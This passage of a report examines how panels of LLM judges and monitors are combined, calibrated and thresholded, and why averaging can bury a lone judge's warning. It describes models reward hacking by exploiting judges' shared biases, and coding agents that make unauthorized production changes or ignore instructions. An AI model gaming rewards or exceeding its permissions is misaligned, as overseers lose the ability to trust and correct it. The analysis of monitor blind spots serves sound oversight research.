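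*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) avoided this problem by including every pair of responses in both orders, so exactly half of the labels fall in each class. Its seven judges were DeepSeek V4 Flash and six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The recalibrated panel had a log loss of 0.101 on RewardBench and 0.557 on LLMBar. Li's figures for the same benchmarks are 0.006 and 0.012. The difference between the panels is unlikely to explain the 46-fold gap on LLMBar.

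Zhu and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the seven judges. The table gives the mean squared error on new items, after recalibration on 300 to 800 labelled ones. For three of the benchmarks, this is the Brier score. On SummEval, the judges instead predict a human rating of a summary, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
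| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Plain average of seven | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Weighted by measured accuracy | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Weights fitted jointly by regression | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Separate estimate for each pattern of verdicts | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |

On RewardBench, the plain average's error was almost a third lower than the best judge's, and fitted weights gave no further improvement. On LLMBar, the average scored 0.245, barely better than the 0.250 a panel would get by answering 50% every time. Fitted weights lowered this to 0.184 using the same verdicts. Averaging had lost most of the information in those verdicts, and recalibrating the average afterwards couldn't recover it.

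LLMBar contains pairs designed to mislead judges, which may explain the difference. In Li's panel, Mistral 7B was right on only 45% of LLMBar pairs and Gemma 2 9B on 41%. Zhu and colleagues also used a Mistral 7B model. A plain average gives a judge this inaccurate as much influence as the best one, while a fitted weight can cancel or reverse its votes.

The labels were necessary for this. Zhu and colleagues also tried estimating each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, using labels only for the final recalibration. On LLMBar, the error of this method was 0.238, compared with 0.183 when they used labels to choose among the weighting methods.

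These results give some support to Li's advice to keep weak judges. When Zhu and colleagues used held-out labels to choose how many of the seven judges to use with the weighting methods, they chose between 6.2 and 7 on average. Always using all seven did at least as well on all four benchmarks.

The method in the last row of the table estimates a separate probability for each pattern of verdicts, which brings it closest to the ideal predictor in Li's proposition. The ideal predictor uses the true probabilities, so an extra judge can't make it worse. This method has to estimate them from data, and seven judges who can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce 2,187 possible patterns, most of which never appear among a few hundred labelled items. Extra judges can therefore make its predictions worse, and on every benchmark it did better with about two to four judges than with all seven.

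The three paired benchmarks are designed to have half of their labels in each class, so the study provides no direct evidence about panels that look for rare failures.

### How a less accurate panel can have a better log loss

In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the full panel of nine on accuracy. The panel's probabilities could still be as good or better, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, while log loss also improves when the panel is less confident in the verdicts it is more likely to get wrong.

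Suppose a judge is right on 84 of 100 items but gives no indication of which ones. Its best option is to state 84% confidence every time, for a log loss of 0.44. Now suppose a panel is right on only 83 items, but its members agree unanimously on 60 of the 100 and are right on 59 of those. The panel is right on 24 of the other 40. If it states 98% confidence on the unanimous items and 60% on the rest, its log loss is 0.32.

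The advantage shrinks if the single judge can tell which items are hard. On JudgeBench, Tian and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was right on 76.9% of pairs and that its stated confidence had a log loss of 0.42. Always stating 76.9% would have given 0.54. Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate, at 77.4%, but its log loss was 0.52, so its stated confidence was much less informative.

DeepSeek-R1's loss of 0.42 is also lower than the 0.545 that Li's 38 judges reached on the same benchmark after temperature scaling. The prompts and test splits differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Li's panel used only the judges' verdicts, and discarding their stated confidence may hurt a panel more than having many judges helps it.

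### Judges that break

A panel's average can also go wrong because one judge malfunctions. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied panels that rate responses on several qualities at once. They found that software failed to read a judge's answer in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%. If the software records unreadable answers as zeros, the panel's average falls for a reason unrelated to the quality of the response.

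Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' ratings. In tests with artificially corrupted ratings, the geometric median stayed much closer to the reference scores than the average did when the corruption was extreme. Three judges with 38 billion parameters in total also beat a single judge with 675 billion when 30% of ratings were corrupted. The plain average did better when the errors were ordinary noise. The tests measured distance from reference scores, not the calibration of probabilities.

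The method would be risky for a monitor because, with only one number per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which ignores a lone judge's warning. The danger it guards against is also smaller for probabilities. Acharya and colleagues proved that one bad judge can distort an average without limit, but only if scores are unbounded. Probabilities are bounded, so one judge in five can move the average by at most 20 percentage points. If the problem is unreadable answers, they can be left out of the average, as Li's method does, without ignoring any judge's warning.

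### Biases that all the judges share

Neither the average nor the median helps if every judge prefers long or well-formatted answers. Shin and Sala (2026) explain in *VoirDire* why the judges' scores alone can't always reveal such a bias. Suppose the scores rise and fall together because of both the quality and the length of the answers. In a simple model with these two factors, swapping their roles leaves the pattern of scores unchanged, so even unlimited unlabelled data couldn't show which factor is quality.

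The method rewrites some of the answers to change their length, formatting or order while trying to keep the content the same. The judges then score both versions. Since the quality should be equal, any consistent difference in scores indicates a bias. The method shrinks the parts of the scores that change most with the rewrites, and gives less weight to combinations of judges whose scores change in the same way.

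Shin and Sala tested this on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. They also tested CARE, an earlier method designed to infer shared biases from the scores alone. The first row of the table gives the mean absolute error in predicting ratings, where lower is better, and the other rows give accuracy.

| | Plain average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, error | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
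| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| CivilComments | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| MT-Bench | 61.3% | 59.4% | 62.4% |

For CARE, the table shows the better of its two versions where Shin and Sala tested both. VoirDire beat the plain average on all 12 datasets, while CARE sometimes did worse than the average. Shin and Sala measured accuracy and average error but didn't test whether the resulting scores work as probabilities, so a developer would still have to recalibrate them. But removing a shared bias can improve the ranking of outputs, which recalibrating the average can't do. For example, if neat formatting makes all five judges less suspicious of a transcript, they may rate a well-presented fake as less suspicious than an untidy but honest output.

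### Repeated samples and combined critiques

Asking one judge several times is cheaper than building a panel, but it removes only the part of the error that varies between samples. If the judge's score for an output has a fixed error b and random noise with variance σ², the average of n samples has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If a judge has a fixed error of 15 percentage points and noise of 10 points, averaging ten samples reduces the typical error only from 18 points to 15.3. The samples may also cluster tightly around the wrong score, as they seemed to with Radharapu and colleagues' Llama judges.

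A related problem affects rankings of models built from many judges' comparisons. *Who can we trust?* uses BT-σ, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking. According to Li, the paper shows that ignoring differences between judges can give confidence intervals that are too narrow and centred on the wrong value. These intervals describe uncertainty about a ranking, not the probability that a particular output is a failure.

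Tian and colleagues proposed having each judge write a critique along with its verdict. Another model, the "fuser", reads all the critiques and verdicts and makes the final decision. They report that the fuser improved both accuracy and calibration compared with majority voting and with votes weighted by confidence.

However, one of their measures, the TH-Score, could mislead a developer. It considers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence, and multiplies the share of items in this group by e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1. A judge that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence each time scores zero, because none of its verdicts fall in the group. If it stated 95% instead, it would score 22.1 on their scale, higher than any of the 14 judges they tested, whose best score was 17.5. The TH-Score therefore isn't a proper scoring rule, and a better TH-Score alone wouldn't show better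 calibration. The Brier score and log loss, which they also report for the single judges, don't have this problem.

A fuser can use evidence that a formula for combining scores cannot. Suppose four judges find nothing wrong with a transcript and the fifth quotes a log entry showing that the tests never ran. In an average, this counts as one high score among five, while a fuser can consider whether the entry supports the accusation. But every verdict then depends on a single model, and a fuser that tends to side with the majority will miss the same failures as a majority vote.

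## Do real panels miss the failures that a minority of judges flag?

In the most direct test so far, the panel did miss such failures. When 14 judges checked feedback on students' programs, a majority vote caught about a fifth of the faulty items, although at least one judge had flagged about three quarters of them. Letting any four judges veto an item raised the share caught to almost a third, but nearly two thirds of the vetoed items were sound. Nobody seems to have measured a panel's calibration and its recall on rare failures in the same experiment.

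### A veto by four judges out of 14

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 LLMs then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 453 of the 5,973 items (7.6%) invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

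Most of the judges rejected less than 25% of the invalid items (their recall, if we treat invalid feedback as the failure) and less than 4% of the valid ones (their false alarm rate). Jain and colleagues call this tendency to accept bad output "agreeableness bias". Overall accuracy hides it because a judge that accepted every item would be right on 92% of them.

The table converts the reported rates into approximate counts. The last row comes from an analysis of how many judges labelled each item correctly.

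| Flag the item when | Recall | False alarm rate | Invalid items caught, of 453 | False alarms, of 5,520 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority rejects it | 19.2% | – | 87 | – | – |
| At least four of 14 reject it | 30.9% | 4.5% | 140 | 248 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejects it | 53.5% | 16.2% | 242 | 894 | 21% |
| Any judge rejects it | 74% | at most 42% | 335 | at most 2,318 | at least 13% |

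Of the invalid items that at least one judge flagged, three quarters got past the majority and more than half got past the veto by four judges. The other 26% of invalid items had no flags, so no way of counting votes could have caught them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge with the highest recall, caught about 102 more invalid items on its own than the veto did. It also raised about 646 more false alarms, or 6.3 for each extra catch. The single judge is therefore the better choice for a user who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not for one who thinks it is only five times as bad, who would do better with the veto.

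It is hard to tell how informative a flag is when only one, two or three judges raise it. About 43% of the invalid items had flags from that few judges, as did up to 37% of the valid ones. If the true figure for valid items is 37%, these flags contained almost no information. But it may be much lower, because the 37% includes items on which some judge gave no readable answer.

The judges' shared errors limited how many invalid items the veto could catch and caused most of its false alarms. If 14 judges each caught 20% of the invalid items independently, only 4% would go unflagged, but 26% did. If each independently flagged 4% of the valid feedback items, four or more judges would flag the same item about 0.2% of the time, but this happened 4.5% of the time.

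### Counting failures without finding them

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They set the veto's threshold at four votes because that gave the smallest maximum error across models, which was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting.

A panel can do well on this measure while missing most failures, because its false alarms offset its misses. Over all six models, the veto flagged about 388 items, or 6.5%, close to the 7.6% that were actually invalid, but it missed 69% of the invalid items.

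Their most accurate method improves the count further without finding any more failures. If π is the true share of failures, the share of items that a judge flags should be

π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate.

With the veto's rates, a model with 10% of its feedback flagged would have a true failure share of about 21%. They fitted this equation jointly to all 14 judges and 14 models, using the labelled models to estimate each judge's rates. The maximum error was 1.2 percentage points with five labelled models and 15.8 with none. The method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it checks.

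Unreadable answers also affected the comparison. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing, and the majority vote's error was 14.8 points before Jain and colleagues recovered most of them. The veto's result hardly changed, because the veto counts a missing answer as no objection. In a monitor with the same default, a judge whose output can't be read could never raise an alarm.

This result comes from one task and from judges dating from 2025 or earlier, and choosing the threshold required labels. The failures were also far more common than those many monitors are meant to detect. If only 0.1% of items were failures, fewer than 1% of the vetoes would be correct at the same recall and false alarm rate.

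### When the panel supplies the reward

Developers also use panels to train models. A reward model is a judge that scores a model's responses during training, and higher scores are meant to go to better responses. A response can get a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being good, which is called reward hacking. If a panel uses the lowest score from its judges, any one judge can veto a response by giving it a low score.

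Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this minimum with the mean and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance between judges. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth and supplied the training labels. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of those labels to simulate disagreement between people.

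They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With flipped labels and selection by the mean, the score kept rising as n increased towards 12,500, but true quality eventually began to fall. This didn't happen with the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, both rules reduced the problem but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

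Disagreement between the judges helps explain the result. With flipped labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial size when the model trained against the mean, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training against the mean had evidently moved the model towards responses that some judges overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from people and reached a different conclusion. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on one summarization task, where the judges' individual errors may have been larger. That fits the earlier result, since flipping a quarter of the labels also adds individual errors.

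They found that the choice of judges mattered too. On the summarization task, responses chosen by a typical single judge beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for a panel of judges that shared their initial training, and 90% for a panel of judges trained separately from the start. Both panels used the mean of their judges' scores.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which response to a prompt is better, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt does not change its comparisons. But if one judge's constant is very low, its score is always the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that kept the scores near zero.

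### Why training makes shared errors matter more

Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that makes all five judges give it the highest possible score. Someone who samples a single output has a 0.1% chance of getting the trick. If a developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning makes the trick more common by rewarding the model for producing it.

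A trick that fools only one judge is much less successful. If that judge gives it 1 and the other four give it 0.2, its average is 0.36, so an honest output that averages 0.7 beats it. Averaging protects against errors made by individual judges, but training can still exploit the errors they share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this by splitting each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If the individual parts are independent and equally large, averaging over J judges leaves the variance of c unchanged and divides that of u by J, as with repeated samples from one judge. The judges' expected disagreement is

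(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

If Var(c) is 0.25 and Var(u) is 1, shared error accounts for 20% of the error variance for a single judge, 56% for a five-judge average and 83% for a 20-judge average. Shared error doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, so penalizing disagreement can't remove it.

They also bound how far selection inflates the winning score. If v is the variance of the average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest score among K candidates exceeds that candidate's true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant bias. In the same example, with 32 candidates, the bound is 2.9 for one judge and 1.8 for five. It would stay above 1.3 however many judges were added, and it would rise with more candidates.

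Eisenstein and colleagues saw shared errors grow in practice. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in their training data for a helpful assistant, but roughly 50% of responses after training against a panel. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The individual judges gave higher scores to the same changes, so a veto rule would have had no dissent to act on. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching theorem that training against a growing panel with a shared bias converges to the model that scores highest on the biased average.

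The outcome also depends on how common the errors are at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with different initial shares of hacks, meaning wrong answers that the judge accepts. Acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout when the initial share was 0.5, but both rose for as long as the experiment ran when it was 0.1.

### Does a better rule or a better judge help more?

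More recent results give little reason to expect much from changing the rule. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for 12 of them, and choosing by the minimum or with the variance penalty gave 13 each. Using only the judge that had looked best on separate data gave nine. A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better, and the test covered only one task, with answers written by a very weak model.

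Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. If rᵢ is judge i's reward, the cautious reward is

−β log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)).

A large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation that works when the rewards are normally distributed.

One of their illustrations is a panel of ten in which eight judges approve a response and two object. If approval is a reward of 1 and an objection is 0, the formula and its approximation give these results:

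| β | Formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At a β of 0.05, the variance penalty gives this response a lower reward than any judge gave it, so it would rank below a response that all ten judges rejected. The penalty also takes as much from a response that two judges approve and eight reject as from one that eight approve and two reject. A veto rule would avoid both problems. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) found that an uncertainty penalty with a weight of 10 worked well in practice, but a weight of 50 stopped the model from learning a stable strategy.

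Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean of the judges' scores when a strong penalty already keeps the model close to its starting point, and the minimum when the reward could be wrong in any direction. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that the spread of the scores reflects how uncertain the reward is, an assumption that fails when judges share errors.

Judge quality seems to matter more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using a single judge that checked responses against a list of criteria. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same responses, and counted a newly credited criterion as wrongly credited only if all three rejected it.

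| Share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini), early to late in training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), throughout training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, measured against the panel's majority. The two figures have different denominators, but a developer who tested the judge only on ordinary responses would have underestimated how often it would be wrong about the responses the model learned to give. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar difference between judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't. Models trained against either kind eventually got almost the highest possible reward. According to a stronger judge, the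 models trained against reasoning judges had really improved, while the others showed severe reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Both gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A second judge of this sort might therefore add few useful objections.

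Even the three strong judges shared one error, which came from the list of criteria. With the list, they preferred the trained model, but strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the list rewarded completeness. If every judge on a panel uses the same incomplete list, a veto can't catch failures that the list omits.

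*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers an alternative that doesn't depend on disagreement between judges. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, and lowers a response's score when the prediction is poor, because the response is then probably unfamiliar. In best-of-n tests, this made selection more resistant to reward hacking. The method might catch a trick that fools every judge, if the trick makes the output look unusual.

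### Monitors of coding agents

The most detailed published comparison of monitors is by Apollo Research. Its researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions and ignored instructions into real coding sessions, and 16 models then scored the sessions for severity from 1 to 10. A separate group of LLMs that were told what had been inserted set the reference scores. Researchers reviewed 100 of these reference scores by hand and agreed with 99.

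This study uses "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a monitor's severity score matches the reference. A score of 6 therefore doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. Even if a monitor matched the severity scale perfectly, we might not know how to convert its scores into probabilities.

Averaging helped slightly by this measure. The best single monitor had a mean absolute error of 0.90 points, the best pair had 0.85 and the best three had 0.82. The rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Apollo Research chose the best panels on the same sessions it tested them on, so these gains are upper limits. Averaging different models worked better than averaging repeated scores from one model, and the best panels always combined models from different companies.

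Two of its examples show how averaging can affect an alarm. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token designed to be public. The table gives the scores from the three monitors that Apollo Research recommends for the best coverage.

| | Unauthorized production run | Public token |
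|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Maximum | 7 | 7 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, the average misses the serious failure, while the maximum catches it but also raises a false alarm about the token. With a threshold of 5, the average gets both right. The maximum can't separate the two sessions at any threshold. Here, averaging lowered the failure's score below 7 but kept it above the harmless session's, so recalibration could fix the miss. Two hand-picked sessions can't show how often recalibration would be enough.

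The panel's score also depends on which monitors it includes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the production run at 2, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each scored it at 5, so a panel of these three would average only 4. Apollo Research found error correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude models often identified a violation but gave it a low score if the work seemed local or internal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often passed conduct that nobody had explicitly forbidden.

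A single monitor's rank correlation also varied by up to about 0.15 between failure types, and most monitors did worst on ignored instructions. The comparison doesn't report recall, so it can't show whether the panel with the lowest average error also catches the most serious failures.

### Is the dissenter perceptive or only strict?

A judge may flag an item that others pass because it detected a problem they missed, or because it flags more items in general. In the second case, a veto mostly lowers the panel's threshold for flagging. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested LLM monitors on several kinds of misbehaviour and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Strictness therefore explains some of the differences between monitors, but far from all. For sycophancy and bias, monitors missed many cases and raised few false alarms whichever prompt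 they used, so more such monitors would probably add few warnings.

Recent models still differ in strictness. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges decided whether answers met particular requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The benchmark uses a majority vote so that no single judge's strictness determines the result. GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed on 88.9% of verdicts, so Gemini could not change the outcome in those cases. Majority voting makes the results more stable, but it would also hide any failure that only the strictest judge recognized. Agreement rates alone are not enough to determine how often that happened.

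Setting a separate threshold for each judge removes most of the difference in strictness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) did this because its judges used different parts of a 0-to-10 scale. It set each judge's threshold in each environment so that the judge would wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. A flag from only one judge is then easier to interpret, because all the judges flag sound outputs equally often. But if three such judges each had a veto, the panel could wrongly flag up to 15% of sound outputs.

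### When judges deliberate

So far the judges have worked separately. In a debate, they read one another's verdicts and reasons and can revise their own before the panel decides. Debate could let a lone correct judge persuade the others with its evidence, but it could also lead that judge to adopt their wrong verdict.

For the five scores of 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the average before discussion is 14.2%. If the judge who gave 60% convinces the other four to raise their scores to 50%, the average becomes 52%. If that judge instead lowers its own score to 10%, the average becomes 4.2%, and the final scores barely reflect its warning.

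Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present a mathematical model of how judges influence one another. They prove that, in this model, debate is more likely to produce correct verdicts than voting without discussion.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), which is unrelated to Jain and colleagues' study of the same short title, found the opposite when judges scored open-ended text. Panels that debated until they agreed matched human scores less well than a single judge. The main cause seemed to be that the judges had been told to play different roles, so discussion may do less harm when they all have the same instructions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) studied how groups of models settle on a biased answer, including in a task where six judges chose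 between two responses over seven rounds.

Even if debate made a panel more accurate, the panel could still miss rare failures. Suppose that when only one judge flags an output, the flag is correct 10% of the time. If that judge always gives in during the debate, the panel is right about 90% of these outputs but misses every failure among them. If only 0.1% of all outputs are failures, these outputs are 100 times as likely as average to be failures, so they may well deserve a person's attention.

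Researchers could take the items where exactly one judge was right before the discussion and report how often the panel was right afterwards, separately for failures and sound items. They could also compare the calibration of the scores before and after the discussion. No published study seems to do both, whether the judges debate one another or listen to two models argue opposite sides.

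## How can a panel be calibrated and still catch rare failures?

A panel can report a recalibrated probability for estimating how many outputs are failures, and raise a separate alarm when a trusted judge flags an output. A developer can also combine the judges' scores using weights fitted to labelled data, or send disputed outputs to a stronger judge or a person. Checking whether any of these methods catches rare failures requires labelled failures, which are scarce. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, finding 100 of them by labelling outputs at random takes about 100,000 labels.

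### One panel, scored three ways

The earlier panel of one specialist and four generalists shows the difference. As before, the base rate is 0.1%, and a third of the failures are visible only to the specialist and the rest only to the generalists. Each judge catches roughly 90% of the failures it can see, but the specialist wrongly flags 0.1% of sound outputs, compared with 5% for each generalist.

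The simplest score is the mean of the five votes. The recalibrated mean replaces each mean with the failure rate among outputs that got that many flags. The fitted combination is a logistic regression, which adds up weights to get the log-odds of failure. It has one weight for a flag from the specialist and one for each possible number of flags from the generalists. Fitting a model to the judges' votes like this is called stacking. The table shows the case where there are enough labels to fit both the recalibrated mean and the regression precisely.

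| Who flags the output | Mean vote | Recalibrated mean | Fitted combination | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist only | 20% | 0.15% | 22% | 23% |
| One generalist | 20% | 0.15% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| Two generalists | 40% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Three generalists | 60% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Four generalists | 80% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When only the specialist flags an output, the recalibrated mean assigns it a 0.15% probability of failure, even though 23% of such outputs fail. The recalibrated mean is still perfectly calibrated, because 0.15% of all outputs with a single flag fail. For each one that the specialist flagged, there are about 160 that a generalist flagged by mistake. The fitted combination distinguishes these two groups because it takes into account which judge raised the flag.

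The next table sets an alarm at 10% for a million outputs, 1,000 of which are failures.

| Alarm | Failures caught, of 1,000 | Caught among the 333 only the specialist can see | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vote above 10% | 973 | 306 | 186,000 |
| Recalibrated mean above 10% | 618 | 4 | 494 |
| Fitted combination above 10% | 914 | 300 | 1,479 |

Recalibrating the mean removes nearly all the false alarms, but the panel then misses nearly all the failures that only the specialist can detect. The fitted combination catches those failures, but raises 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra failure caught. That is worthwhile for the engineer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

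### Keeping a separate alarm

In this example, the company can raise alarms for exactly the same outputs without fitting a combination. It keeps the recalibrated mean as its probability of failure, and raises an alarm when that probability passes 10% or when the specialist flags the output. The recalibrated probabilities still add up to 1,000 failures, so the monthly count stays right.

This design needs few labels. The main risk of giving one judge a veto is too many false alarms, and the company can limit that risk using unlabelled outputs. Since almost all outputs are sound, a judge's false alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of outputs it flags. The specialist flags 0.13% of all outputs, so a veto can add at most about 1,300 false alarms per million outputs. People can read a few hundred of the flagged outputs to find out whether the specialist's flags are any good.

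If nobody knows which judge is the specialist, each judge can have its own alarm with a strict threshold. The combined false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate ones. A company that can review 1,000 false alarms per million outputs could therefore allow each of five judges 200. But a judge that contributes nothing still uses up a fifth of the reviewers' time.

A transcript can have a stated probability of 0.15% and still set off the alarm, because the probability is for all transcripts with one flag, while the alarm depends on which judge raised the flag. Anyone who sees both outputs needs to know this, since they look contradictory.

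### What should a fitted combination use?

Probabilities give the developer more information than votes. As well as the separate scores, the regression can include the highest score and a measure of disagreement, such as the variance. The highest score is useful when any one of the judges might be the only one to detect the problem. In the earlier example, where one judge gave a real failure 90% and the other four gave it 5%, the average ranked it below a harmless output that all five scored at 30%. Adding the highest score to the average with a weight of only 0.14 ranks the failure above the harmless output.

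Disagreement between judges could count for or against an output, since it might mean that one judge has found a failure or that one judge is unreliable. Only labelled data can show which is more common. As with an average, the developer should then recalibrate the regression's output rather than the judges' separate scores.

A developer with plenty of labels could skip the regression and estimate a separate failure rate for every pattern of verdicts. In their comparison of seven judges, Zhu and colleagues tested this method against simpler combinations, such as averages and regressions, in 20 settings with 20 to 800 labels for fitting.

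The simple combinations had lower error than the table in 16 of the 20 settings, and in 11 of these the difference was too large to put down to chance. The biggest gap was on LLMBar with 300 labels, where the simple combinations had a mean squared error of 0.183, compared with 0.204 for the table. In the four settings where the table did better, its error was lower by at most 0.0023. Adding terms for pairs of judges to the regressions didn't help, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the separate verdicts.

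The table did best when Zhu and colleagues created artificial data with a pattern that no simple combination of votes could represent. They made the correct label depend on whether the number of positive votes from six judges was odd or even, so one judge's vote gave no information about the label unless the other five were known. With 16 labels, 77% of new items had vote patterns that did not appear in the labelled data, and the table's error was 0.224. With 512 labels, every new item's pattern appeared there, and the error fell to 0.061.

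Real failures are unlikely to depend on parity, but the panel with the specialist has a milder interaction. Two flags from generalists add little to a flag from the specialist, because the two kinds of judge detect different failures. The regression still adds the weights, so it gives an output flagged by the specialist and two generalists a 94% chance of failure when the true figure is 23%. A table of failure rates by flag pattern would correct this, but only about 18 outputs in a million have that pattern, so a developer would have to label an enormous number of random outputs to estimate its failure rate.

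Choosing a method requires labels, as does fitting it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the combinations and a quarter to choose between the results, but other splits worked about as well in their tests. With very few labels, choosing freely between methods can increase the error. On RewardBench with 16 labels, weighting the judges by accuracy had an error of 0.034, while picking whichever method looked best had an error of 0.041. On LLMBar, the free choice did slightly better.

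These label counts would be far too low if failures were rare. About 150 of 300 LLMBar labels fall in each class, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need 150,000 labels to contain 150 failures.

### Where to set the alarm

The right threshold follows from the costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. For an output with failure probability p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is worth raising when

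p > F/(F + M).

This gives the 10% threshold for the engineer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%.

Sometimes even a correct alarm costs money, because a person has to read the transcript. Suppose a review costs $20, an undetected failure costs $1,000 and reviewers recognize 80% of the failures they read. Reviewing a real failure then saves $800 on average, so the alarm should go off when p is above 20/800, or 2.5%.

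Both rules need a probability that is accurate near the threshold. Developers who lack one can choose the threshold directly, by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on labelled validation data kept separate from the test data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for Google DeepMind's monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, giving the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate.

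That sounds as if they considered a false alarm worse than a miss, but error rates are not costs. The false alarm rate applies to all the ordinary requests, and the miss rate only to the few attacks. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, giving the two rates weights of 10 and 1 is the same as setting

M/F = (1/10) × (1 − π)/π.

Under these weights, a miss would count as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if 0.1% of requests were attacks, and about 10 times as bad if 1% were. A developer who copies them to a different monitor could therefore end up with a very different trade-off between misses and false alarms.

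### Sending disputed outputs to another judge

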